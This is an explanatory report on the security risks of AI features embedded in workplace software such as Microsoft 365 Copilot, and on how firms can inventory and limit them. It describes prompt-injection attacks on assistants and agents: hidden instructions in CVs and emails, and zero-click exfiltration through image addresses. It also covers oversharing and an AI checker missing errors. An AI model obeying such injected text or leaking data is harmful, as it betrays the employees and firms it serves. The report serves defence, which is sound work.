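# Security and governance risks of AI features embedded in ordinary business software

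## What an AI feature inside business software is and how it can fail

An embedded AI feature is a language model or other AI component that a software company builds into a product used for ordinary work, such as email or customer records. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. For example, it can take a long email thread and a request for a summary, and write the summary. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an embedded AI feature that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and help desks, customer databases and workplace chat tools now have their own. A feature that answers requests using company data is an assistant. If it can also act, for example by sending messages or changing records, it is an agent. One suite can contain both. Copilot answers questions about a firm's documents, while Copilot Cowork, according to Microsoft, carries out tasks across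 Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other applications.

Most of the security risk arises because these features read text that anybody may have written, and do so with the permissions of the employee using them.

### The path of one request

Suppose a sales manager opens Word and asks Copilot to summarise where a customer's contract renewal stands. The model's training doesn't cover that customer, so the software must first find the relevant material and give it to the model. This step is called retrieval, or "grounding" in Microsoft's terms. Copilot does it through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to an organisation's emails, chats and documents, and Microsoft limits the search to what the signed-in user may open. Microsoft says the material can include emails, files, chats, meetings, attachments and public web pages. Much of it comes from outside the firm, including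 customers' emails, suppliers' invoices and strangers' web pages, so retrieval is the main point at which outside text enters.

The software then combines the retrieved text with the manager's request and its own standing instructions, and sends them to the model as a single input. Microsoft says the software processes the model's answer before displaying it. This processing includes further retrieval, "responsible AI" checks, security and privacy reviews, and generating commands for the application to carry out. Word then shows the manager the summary, and Copilot keeps the exchange in her chat history.

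Data can leave when the software displays an answer. If the answer contains the web address of an image, a program that displays formatted text may fetch the image automatically. Whoever runs the server at that address then sees the full address, including any company data the model wrote into it. Image loading is therefore an outward channel, meaning a route by which data can leave. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists it among such channels, along with links for the user to click and requests to other programs. Agents have more obvious channels, such as email, which they can send to an outsider.

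Several companies are involved in this request. Microsoft runs the application, the retrieval and the checks. The manager's employer sets the permissions that limit retrieval. Another company may supply the model. According to an older Microsoft page, Copilot uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, not OpenAI's public one. But some Copilot features now use Anthropic's models, which Microsoft excludes from its EU Data Boundary, its commitment about where it processes European customers' data.

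### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Joining everything into one input creates a weakness that programmers have mostly fixed in older software. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type SQL into an ordinary web form and have the database run it. Programmers stopped this "SQL injection" with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

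Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or maker. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now considers the analogy dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed as cleanly as SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the Centre, David C explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and has no separate place for data.

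(Jailbreaking is a different problem, though people often use the two names interchangeably. In a jailbreak the user tricks the model into breaking its maker's rules. In prompt injection the user is usually the victim. Willison complains that developers who mix the two up dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's embarrassment.)

Developers try to mark the boundary by labelling retrieved text or warning the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation based on measurements inside the models. They wrapped identical passages in labels for different roles, such as user or tool, and trained simple classifiers to recognise each label from the model's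 internal activity. Then they ran the classifiers on text whose style contradicted its label. Text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion of this kind and 70% where they found the most.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that no guarantee is available as long as the separation has to happen inside the model. Part of their argument concerns the vectors, or lists of numbers, by which a model represents text. Take one such vector and guess whether it came from trusted instructions or from untrusted content, with each equally likely beforehand. The best possible guesser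 still errs with probability

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' vectors lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At a TV of 0.9 the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The word "the" gets the same starting vector in a system instruction as in a stranger's email, so at that stage there is always some overlap and the error cannot be zero.

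Context changes the vectors deeper in the model, where Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues are a fair reason to accept the assumption. The theorem doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, and an error rate above zero may be very small. It also doesn't apply to systems in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow. This exemption is probably the most useful part of the paper for defenders.

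Model suppliers do not dispute the general conclusion. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but that one attack outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. Even a model that resists most hostile text is a poor sole defense, because an attacker can try again.

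Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave an agent vulnerable to false data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that such data can corrupt what an agent does without giving it any instruction. An agent that pays invoices might ignore every command hidden in them and still send money to the wrong account because the account number on an invoice was false.

### The confused deputy

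Part of this problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code for the machine, had permission to write in its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to it because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

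Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It got some authority from the user and some from its own position in the system, and could not keep the two kinds of authority apart.

An office assistant is in much the same position. An outsider cannot open a firm's contracts folder, but can email an employee who can. If the employee's assistant retrieves that email and follows instructions in it to open the folder, it does so with the employee's permissions. Microsoft says Copilot reaches only data the user may see. That can remain true during such an attack, because the permission check applies to the employee's account, which has access, even though the request came from someone else.

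Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to give it a separate permission for each file, so that it wrote the user's output with the user's authority and its statistics with its own. This works because a programmer can find the line of code that writes the debugging output and attach the right permission to it. A language model has no such line, because the employee's request and the stranger's email both contribute to the same prediction. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises limiting the damage that a confused assistant can do, and considering whether to use a language model at all if the remaining risk is too great for the system.

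### Three conditions for data theft

How much damage is possible depends on what the assistant can reach and where its output can go. Willison reduces the case of theft to three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- an outward channel

An attacker can trick an AI assistant into leaking private data if the assistant can access that data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. An office assistant meets the first two almost by definition, since a mailbox holds private data and accepts text from strangers. Defence therefore depends heavily on restricting the outward channel, and Willison reports that vendors have usually closed that channel to fix the flaws researchers found. These fixes don't cover tools that customers combine themselves, because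 a newly connected tool can supply the missing condition.

OpenAI uses a looser version of the same idea. An attacker needs a source, meaning some way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This version covers more than theft, since an agent that cannot send data outside can still delete records or approve a payment.

### Four kinds of failure

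Some failures don't require an attacker. According to Microsoft, Copilot shows a user any company data that the user has at least permission to view. Suppose the personnel department once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, and nobody ever came across it. An employee asks the assistant what people in her grade earn, and it retrieves the spreadsheet and tells her. This is exposure through existing permissions. It results from oversharing, which means access permissions that let more employees read a document than its owner intended. The spreadsheet was already overshared before the assistant was introduced, but it was safe in practice because it was hard to find.

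In prompt injection, hostile text takes over an AI feature. David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the application. If the tool obeys, the candidate controls the firm's decision, even though no data leaves the firm. Prompt injection can also be used to steal data, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers at Aim Labs reported in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning it needed nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the product. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports three more such methods, under the name ReLeak.

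The assistant can also simply make a mistake. For example, it may summarise a contract and give the notice period as 60 days when it is 30. This can happen even when the permissions are right, nobody has tampered with anything, and the summary links to the correct document.

Some products now try to catch such errors with a second AI, the checker, which examines the output of the first, the writer. In Microsoft's Researcher, for example, a feature called Critique can have a second model review a report that the first one wrote. The fourth kind of failure is a checker that misses the error. If the checker accepts the 60 days in the contract summary, the firm may be worse off than with no checker, because an employee who knows the summary has been checked has less reason to open the contract.

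One incident can involve more than one of these failures. For instance, oversharing increases what an attacker can steal through a takeover, because the assistant can access whatever its user can.

### The companies involved

The vendor is the firm that sells the software, the model supplier is the firm whose model runs inside it, and the deployer is the firm that uses the software. A subprocessor is a company to which the vendor passes customer data for processing. One company can hold two of these roles. In Copilot, for example, Anthropic is both a model supplier and a subprocessor. Microsoft contractually requires its subprocessors to meet its security standards and to use the data only for the service it hired them to provide.

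A failure can occur without any of these companies having plainly broken a promise. Suppose a hostile email causes an assistant to send a confidential contract to an outsider through an image address. The model followed the instructions in the email, but its supplier can answer that it has publicly called prompt injection unsolved. The vendor's software fetched the image, but the vendor can answer that its documentation leaves permissions to the customer and that the contract was in a folder open to the whole company. The deployer left that folder open, but it had no say in how the software retrieves emails or displays images. Each of the three can blame the other two, because a change by any one of them might have prevented the theft.

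When a firm buys a chatbot, it normally reviews the product and decides what data the chatbot may use. An embedded AI feature arrives in software the firm has already approved, perhaps years earlier, and uses access that employees already have. A purchased chatbot can gain the same access if someone connects it to the company's mail, but connecting it is at least a separate step.

Microsoft's introduction of Anthropic's models shows how this happens. At first, administrators had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own commercial terms. On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a subprocessor under Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft switched the models on by default for most commercial customers. It left them off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft later gave customers in those places a separate setting for Copilot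 in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. According to the notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, this setting was on by default, with some exceptions, and from 4 May 2026 the processing for Excel and PowerPoint would take place outside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft announced these changes and provided a switch to turn the models off, but if an administrator missed the notice, another company could begin processing the firm's data without anyone at the firm deciding to allow it.

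## Finding which AI features are already switched on

An administrator who missed Microsoft's notices about Anthropic would have seen the same Word icon and paid the same bill as before. A firm can't limit or test a feature it doesn't know about, so the first step is to find out which AI features are switched on.

### How AI gets into approved software

The simplest way for an AI feature to get switched on is through an update that enables it by default. In May 2026 Microsoft began letting Copilot edit Word documents with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and left this on by default outside the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. Customers didn't have to install anything. Claude comes with the existing Copilot licence at no extra cost, according to *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026), so there was also no purchase to trigger a review.

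A product can also keep its name while the model behind it changes. According to Berry, Copilot Cowork and AI in SharePoint both run on Claude and offer no choice of model, and it isn't always clear which model some other features use. The model affects where data is processed. OpenAI's models run inside Microsoft's own Azure cloud, but in June 2026, when Berry last updated the report, requests to Claude left Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mostly in the United States.

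A new model may therefore bring a new subprocessor. Microsoft names Fireworks AI, which runs open models, as well as Anthropic, and advises customers to check the status of each AI subprocessor because some are on by default.

Employees also bring in AI by connecting add-ons. A common example is the notetaker bot, which joins video meetings and writes the minutes. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* includes two planned Teams controls for these bots: a list of permitted bots, due in January 2027, and reports of detected bots, due to be generally available in February. Other add-ons ask the employee to approve access to a mailbox or a customer database. One click creates an access token that can keep working long after the employee has forgotten about it. Thieves can use these tokens too, as they did in 2025 with tokens belonging to the sales chatbot Drift.

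### Why a list of applications misses them

Many firms already run software that looks for unapproved applications, usually by watching network traffic and logins. This software will detect a notetaker that an employee signed up for, because the notetaker has its own web address, but it will miss Claude inside Word, because the application still appears as Microsoft 365 after the feature is switched on. The employee's laptop connects only to Microsoft, whose servers pass the request on to Anthropic, so blocking Anthropic's website at the office firewall makes no difference.

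Usage logs may not show which AI features are switched on. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthrophic Models by Default*, written before the January 2026 change, found that administrators reading the audit records for Researcher, Copilot's report-writing agent, had to guess whether GPT or Claude had done the work. Microsoft shows a label in Copilot when Claude is in use, but this doesn't help someone trying to count features across a company.

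### Where to look

Six sources are worth searching, and none is sufficient alone.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator console | Which settings are on today, and for whom | Features that have no switch of their own |
| Vendor change notices | What will change, and when | Whether the change has reached this firm |
| Subprocessor list | Which companies may process data, for which service and where | Whether the firm uses the feature |
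| Connected-app grants | Outside programs that hold access, and their permissions | AI that the vendor built in |
| Contracts | What the vendor may do with the data | What is switched on |
| Interviews | What people use, and for which tasks | Features that people don't recognise as AI |

The admin console is the first place to check because it shows the current settings. In Microsoft 365, the relevant page is "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors", under Copilot, then Settings. One switch there can control several features. Microsoft's change notice *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) says that Critique and Council have no separate controls and that both turn on when Anthropic's models are enabled. (Council runs the same question through GPT and Claude and compares the two reports.) The notice also says "No compliance considerations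 identified", but a firm with rules about where its data goes should not rely on that statement.

Change notices don't stay current for long. The notice about Critique expired in May 2026, and Microsoft's Message Center, where administrators read these notices, shows only the current version of each. A firm that wants a record of what it was told, and when, needs to save copies.

An organisation also needs to keep checking for news about default settings, because a correct statement about them can go out of date within days. On 5 November 2026, Lamanna (2026), who runs Copilot at Microsoft, wrote in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude was disabled by default in the EU and EFTA and that administrators could turn it on. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft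 would turn Claude on there on 9 December for every customer that had not made a choice.

Subprocessor lists change more slowly and contain less information about any one customer. The list that Microsoft (2025) issued in February 2025, before Anthropic was added, gives the service, activity and processing location for each outside technology supplier. Some entries are precise, but others are very broad. The entry for Akamai, which delivers web content, covers any Microsoft online service, worldwide. Microsoft automatically notifies Microsoft 365 administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK when the list changes, but customers elsewhere have to sign up for notifications.

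The signed contract on file with the legal department may also be out of date. On 15 November 2026, Microsoft added usage conditions for Copilot Credits and clarified its terms on the responsible use of AI (Microsoft, *Summary of Changes*, 2026).

Interviews work better when the interviewer asks employees about their tasks rather than whether they use AI. An employee who says she doesn't use AI may still mention that a bot writes the minutes of the Monday meeting when asked who writes them.

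### One entry, worked through

Each feature found in the search needs an inventory entry. The entry should let someone who has never used the feature judge what could go wrong with it, and should name the event that will make that judgement out of date. The entry below is for Researcher, as a British firm might write it on 5 December 2026 if nobody there had ever changed the Anthropic setting.

| Field | Researcher in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
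|---|---|
| Purpose | Writes research reports from the web and company material |
| Data read | Web pages, and the emails, files and chats that the user may open |
| Actions allowed | Searches and writes a report; test whether it can send or change anything |
| Model supplier | OpenAI; Anthropic as well from 9 December |
| Storage location and retention | Anthropic processes requests in the US; ask Microsoft how long it keeps them |
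| Default state | Anthropic off; on for all users from 9 December if the firm makes no choice |
| Owner | Head of research for its use, Microsoft 365 administrator for the setting |
| Next review | Before 9 December, then at any new model, supplier, processing location or power to act |

The default state takes the most checking, because it depends on the region and the date. Even where Microsoft switched Anthropic on in January, the feature did not arrive with the setting. According to Microsoft's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, the company first promised Claude in Researcher by the end of January, then reported on 2 February that it needed longer for "additional validation". An administrator who found no Claude in Researcher in January could have wrongly concluded that it would still be absent in March.

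In the EU and EFTA countries, as in the UK, the default changes on 9 December, but the plans for processing the data differ. Lamanna promises processing inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by The Register that Anthropic will process UK data in the US, and ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has not publicly committed to processing it in the UK. Berry found no Anthropic models in Microsoft's government or sovereign clouds, and according to Microsoft's documentation from early 2026, administrators there have no switch to check.

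Until now, administrators in these regions could limit Claude to Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft is retiring that option in the December change and, according to ChangePilot, will move customers who have it to "All users", which makes Claude available across Copilot and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some of these customers never chose the limited option, because it was on by default from May, according to the notice reproduced by itelio. Microsoft will keep existing selections of all users, no users, or specific users and groups.

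Turning Anthropic on also affects employees who never pick Claude from a menu. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that Critique, in which GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it, then becomes the default. (At first only customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, had this.) A user who leaves the menu alone therefore sends the draft, including any company material in it, to a second supplier.

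Retention has its own field because two models from the same supplier can come with different terms. Microsoft's contract covers ordinary Claude models in Copilot, but not Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic stores the data from those two models under its own terms, mostly for up to 30 days according to Constantin. Both stay off until an administrator opts in, and the December change does not change that. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that Microsoft temporarily barred its own staff from using Fable 5 in June 2026 over data retention. Fable 5 is labelled "preview" in Copilot, but Microsoft warns that the label describes how finished a model is and does not by itself describe how the model handles data.

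### How many firms are in this position

The available figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps* reports research by Optro, formerly AuditBoard, which sells governance software. The research found that 56% of organisations use AI embedded in vendors' tools, close to the 63% that use generative AI, while only 34% keep a formal inventory of AI models. The respondents included decision-makers in audit, risk, compliance and IT. Security MEA does not say how many people responded or how the questions were worded.

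The 56% reflects only the embedded AI that respondents knew about, and 44% of Optro's respondents worried that employees were unaware of it. The true share could well be higher, even though the sponsor had an interest in a large number. The 34% is harder to interpret, because a firm might keep a careful list of software features and still answer no to a question about an "AI model inventory".

CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed security leaders about Copilot. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled it for fear of exposing confidential data, but later attributes only 73% of those delays and cancellations to that fear. If both figures are right, about half of organisations (73% of two-thirds) held back for this reason. "Delayed or cancelled" also groups firms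 that waited two weeks to fix their permissions with firms that gave up on the product. The results by seniority, three quarters of top executives against 60% of managers, seem to count people who ordered a delay rather than organisations. Palmer doesn't give the sample size or the questions.

The two percentages are reasonable evidence that many security staff worry about oversharing and that inventories are far from universal, but I would not present either as a measurement in a board paper.

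### Switching off first, or allowing and reviewing

According to Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, the European Parliament emailed its members in February 2026 to say that it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on their corporate tablets because its IT department could not guarantee the security of the tools' data. The Parliament explained that some features sent data off the device for tasks the device could have handled, and that it was still assessing how much data reached the service providers.

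Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* calls the measure temporary and says it also covered laptops, but it relies on the same email, so it is not independent confirmation. The Parliament declined to tell Politico which features it had disabled, which seems closer to confirmation than denial. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), classes the decision as a precaution and records no actual harm.

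Switching AI features off makes sense for an organisation that can't find out where its data goes, but it has drawbacks. Berry notes that Copilot Cowork and AI in SharePoint stop working if a firm disables Anthropic, and employees who lose a tool may paste the same documents into a public chatbot, where the firm has no control. Allowing features and reviewing them afterwards avoids this, but only works if somebody reads the notices in time. British customers who learned of the December change from Constantin's article had four weeks' notice.

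In April 2026 Microsoft began rolling out a control that limits an outside model supplier to chosen users or groups, so a firm can let ten people try Claude while it stays off for everyone else. For a new supplier, or a feature that gains the ability to act, it seems better to start with everyone off and then open it to such a group. A slow review delays a convenient feature by some weeks, but a firm that learns too late that a feature was on cannot retrieve data another company has already processed. To keep Claude off, the administrator has to select "No users" explicitly, because on 9 December Microsoft will keep that setting but switch Claude on for firms where it was off only because nobody had decided.

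## Limiting what each feature can read and do

If a firm leaves a feature on, it has to decide how much the feature can reach. By default, Copilot can reach everything its user can open, because Microsoft runs each prompt with that person's permissions. This is much safer than giving Copilot access to all the company's files, but it makes the assistant only as safe as the firm's file permissions, which are often poor.

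### Why old permissions matter more now

According to *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026), Microsoft's customers were unprepared for AI when Copilot launched in March 2023. Permissions were "an unmanaged jungle", and many files were protected only by obscurity. More than 30 million people now have paid Copilot licences.

Much oversharing comes from shortcuts. Microsoft lists sharing with "everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains the whole staff, among the common causes. A site owner in a hurry picks that group to avoid entering names one by one, and the choice stays in force for years. Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that suggested documents to employees, caused an uproar when it exposed such files. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) attributes the problem to careless site permissions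 rather than to Delve. Copilot is even better at finding documents.

A hypothetical firm with 2,000 employees keeps 500 confidential merger files on a site meant for 12 people, but somebody once shared the site with the whole company. If each pairing of a person with a file they can open is counted once, the firm has 500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 pairings instead of the intended 500 × 12 = 6,000.

The extra 994,000 pairs existed before the assistant did, but people rarely used them. Suppose each of the 1,988 employees who shouldn't see the files had one chance in 10,000 of stumbling on one in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would is 1 − 0.9999^1988, or about 18%. If an assistant that searches everything for every question raises each person's chance to one in 1,000, that rises to 86%. Both per-person rates are made up, and the calculation treats employees as independent, but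 it shows how a small change per person can make an unlikely leak probable.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, makes the same point about effort in John (2026), *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. He argues that permission systems were built on the assumption that enough friction would deter curious people, and that agents don't get tired. This argument holds up without a count of incidents, which Bargury doesn't give. He says only that Zenity, which sells monitoring for agents, has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees.

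### Hiding sites, labelling files and repairing permissions

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot and publishes a plan for reducing it. The plan has an optional pilot before the main deployment and routine upkeep afterwards. The remedies differ considerably in how much work they take and which problems they fix.

The quickest option is to hide a site from the assistant's search. In SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, an administrator can turn on Restricted Content Discovery to keep the site's files out of Copilot's search and company-wide search. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, permissions don't change, so anyone with access can still open the files, and Copilot in Word can still summarise one that is open. The merger site would still have its 1,000,000 pairs, but employees would again have to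 find the files themselves.

The switch doesn't work on OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and it can take over a week to have its full effect on a site with more than 500,000 items. It also originally left files visible to anyone who had recently opened them. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that this exception would end, then revised the timetable on 4 August, so administrators should check whether it still applies at their firm. Hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers worse. Microsoft recommends the switch for high-risk sites, as a temporary measure while somebody repairs the permissions.

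Some firms use an older tool, Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits Copilot's search to an approved list of sites. Microsoft offered it as an optional step in its pilot guidance. It stops working after 31 January 2027, and *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (Microsoft, 2026) says the old settings won't transfer to the replacement. If a firm set up the tool and forgot about it, its hidden files could reappear in Copilot in February 2027. *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (Berry, 2026) warns that the replacement may require extra licences.

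Labels take more work but let a firm choose file by file. A sensitivity label marks a document or email as, for example, "Confidential", and a data-loss prevention rule sets what software may do with items that carry the label. One such rule stops Copilot from using the contents of labelled items in its answers. Bertram (2026) points out in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that this protection requires both the rule and a label on the file. If staff labelled 400 of the 500 merger files, the other 100 would still give Copilot 200,000 pairs to work with. Bertram adds that a firm on Microsoft's cheaper E3 plan can't run this rule without an add-on, even if it pays for Copilot.

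The rule also has gaps that Microsoft documents. Copilot can still name a blocked file in its citations, and the name alone can reveal a lot, as with "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", the file in the comedy sketch that prompted John's article. The rule doesn't scan files that a user uploads into a prompt, and it doesn't apply to calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. It originally covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Office files stored anywhere, including on a laptop, starting in mid-April.

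Encryption is a stronger control for the few files that no AI should ever read. Bertram explains that Copilot can't summarise an encrypted file unless the label grants a right called "extract". Withholding that right also stops people from copying text from the file.

Repairing permissions takes longest because somebody has to know who needs each file. It is the only remedy that reduces the merger site from 1,000,000 pairs to 6,000, and it protects the files from curious colleagues and all programs, including Copilot. A shortcut in SharePoint, Restricted Access Control, limits a whole site to named groups regardless of what anyone shared earlier. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that the restriction would also apply to search results across Microsoft 365.

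Reports showing which sites are open to the most people are a better starting point than lists of the most visited sites. Microsoft's pilot guidance starts with the 100 most visited sites, checks them for sensitive material and gives Copilot access to the low-risk ones. That made sense when the firm could confine Copilot to an approved list. Without such a list, the concern is rarely visited sites, such as a merger site with 12 regular readers, which will never rank among the most visited. The firm can hide the worst sites from search the same day, fix their permissions over the following weeks, and then make them searchable again. Labels are still useful after that for material that authorized readers may see but that the firm doesn't want in a model's input.

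### The February 2026 labelling fault

In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders that were labelled confidential, even though customers had correctly set up the labelling rule to prevent this. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft's advisory of 3 February attributed it to a "code issue", and a fix was rolling out by 10 February. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft's notice shows that the email version of the rule was scheduled for general release in August 2025, about five months before the first reports. The Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article raised the possibility that the fault had been there from the start.

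Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That seems right, since these were the users' own emails, and it makes the fault much less serious than a leak between colleagues. But the rule meant to keep confidential emails away from the model still failed. Keeping them away matters because a hostile email can only make an assistant leak what the assistant can read.

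A firm could have caught the fault by sending one email labelled Confidential and asking Copilot Chat about it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros ran this test after the fix had arrived, using a message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the contents. The same test in late January would probably have produced a summary, because sending an email leaves a copy in Sent Items.

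A fuller version of the test puts a labelled message in each folder, each with a different invented name, next to an unlabelled message that Copilot should be able to find. Without the unlabelled message, a tester can't tell whether the rule is working or the search index hasn't been updated yet. Microsoft says a changed rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that new rules took days, even though the administrator's portal showed synchronisation as complete. The firm should wait for the test to pass before telling anyone that the files are safe, and repeat it every month or so, because an update can break a rule.

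### Whose rights an agent uses

The user's permissions limit what an assistant that only answers questions can access. An agent, however, may act with the permissions of the person using it, the person who built it, or an account of its own.

| Agent acts with | What it can reach | Main danger | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current user's rights | What that user may open | Oversharing, and misuse of the user's access | Tasks done while the user is present |
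| Its builder's rights | What the builder may open, whoever is asking | Users get data or powers they don't have | Trials with harmless data |
| A separate account | What the firm grants that account | Access that grows unnoticed; theft of the account's credentials | Scheduled and background work |

The least obvious risk comes from agents that run with their builder's access rights. For example, a personnel manager might make an agent to answer questions about holiday allowances and connect it to the staff database with her own login. Every employee who uses the agent then queries the database with the manager's rights. If one asks about a colleague's sick leave, the database will return the record because the manager's login is authorised to read it.

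According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio uses the current user's credentials by default and warns builders before they publish if they have switched to their own credentials. Administrators can now block that switch. The control was due on 25 August 2026 and is off by default, according to the notice reproduced by itelio.

A firm that bans builders' credentials and allows only users' credentials would presumably stop some agents from working. An agent that answers emails overnight, for example, has no user signed in. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* therefore recommends the builder's credentials for such agents, with minimal rights and close monitoring. A separate account for the agent looks better, because the agent's actions then don't depend on one employee's login, which may have far more access than the agent needs. Microsoft now offers agents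 their own identity and even their own mailbox, and it blocks these identities from receiving many of its most powerful roles.

Agents with separate accounts can still be compromised together. In Microsoft's system, each agent has its own permissions, but its credentials belong to a shared template called a blueprint. Compass Security (2026) notes that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent made from it, so it would be unwise to give an agent that approves payments the same blueprint as one that answers questions about holidays.

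### Reading, writing and sending

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. It matters more for agents than for most software because they chain actions across systems "while no single human explicitly approves each step" (Microsoft, 2026).

It helps to set separate limits on reading, writing and sending. For example, a help desk agent that handles complaints about late deliveries needs to read the complaint and that customer's orders, but not the whole customer database. It needs to add notes to the ticket, but not to delete tickets or change prices. It needs to reply to the address on the ticket, but not to an address that appears in the message. If a hostile message takes over the agent, the reading limit restricts what data the attacker can steal, the writing limit protects the records, and the sending limit may stop the data from reaching the attacker.

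Software outside the model has to enforce all this, because the model may follow the stranger's email instead of the firm's instructions.

Some tasks need a power that is dangerous if misused, and there the agent should stop and ask. Confirmation makes sense for actions that are hard to undo or that cross the firm's boundary:

- sending a message or file to a new outside address
- making a payment, or changing the account number for one
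- deleting records
- giving a person or program more access

Employees don't need to approve searches, drafts or internal notes that anyone can correct. If they must approve forty harmless steps a day, they will start approving steps without reading them.

The confirmation box should show the actual recipient, amount and attachment, taken from the command that the software is about to run. A summary by the model isn't good enough, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the summary. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so actions that need confirmation should wait in a queue until morning.

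### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 thieves got past all such limits at many companies by stealing access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft. Drift talks to visitors on a company's website and passes sales leads to its staff. To do this it connects to other systems, most often Salesforce, a customer database. For each connection, Drift stores an access token that it uses in place of a password.

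According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, where programmers store code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's systems. They then moved into Drift's cloud servers at Amazon and took customers' tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reported that Salesloft had not said how they got into the GitHub account.

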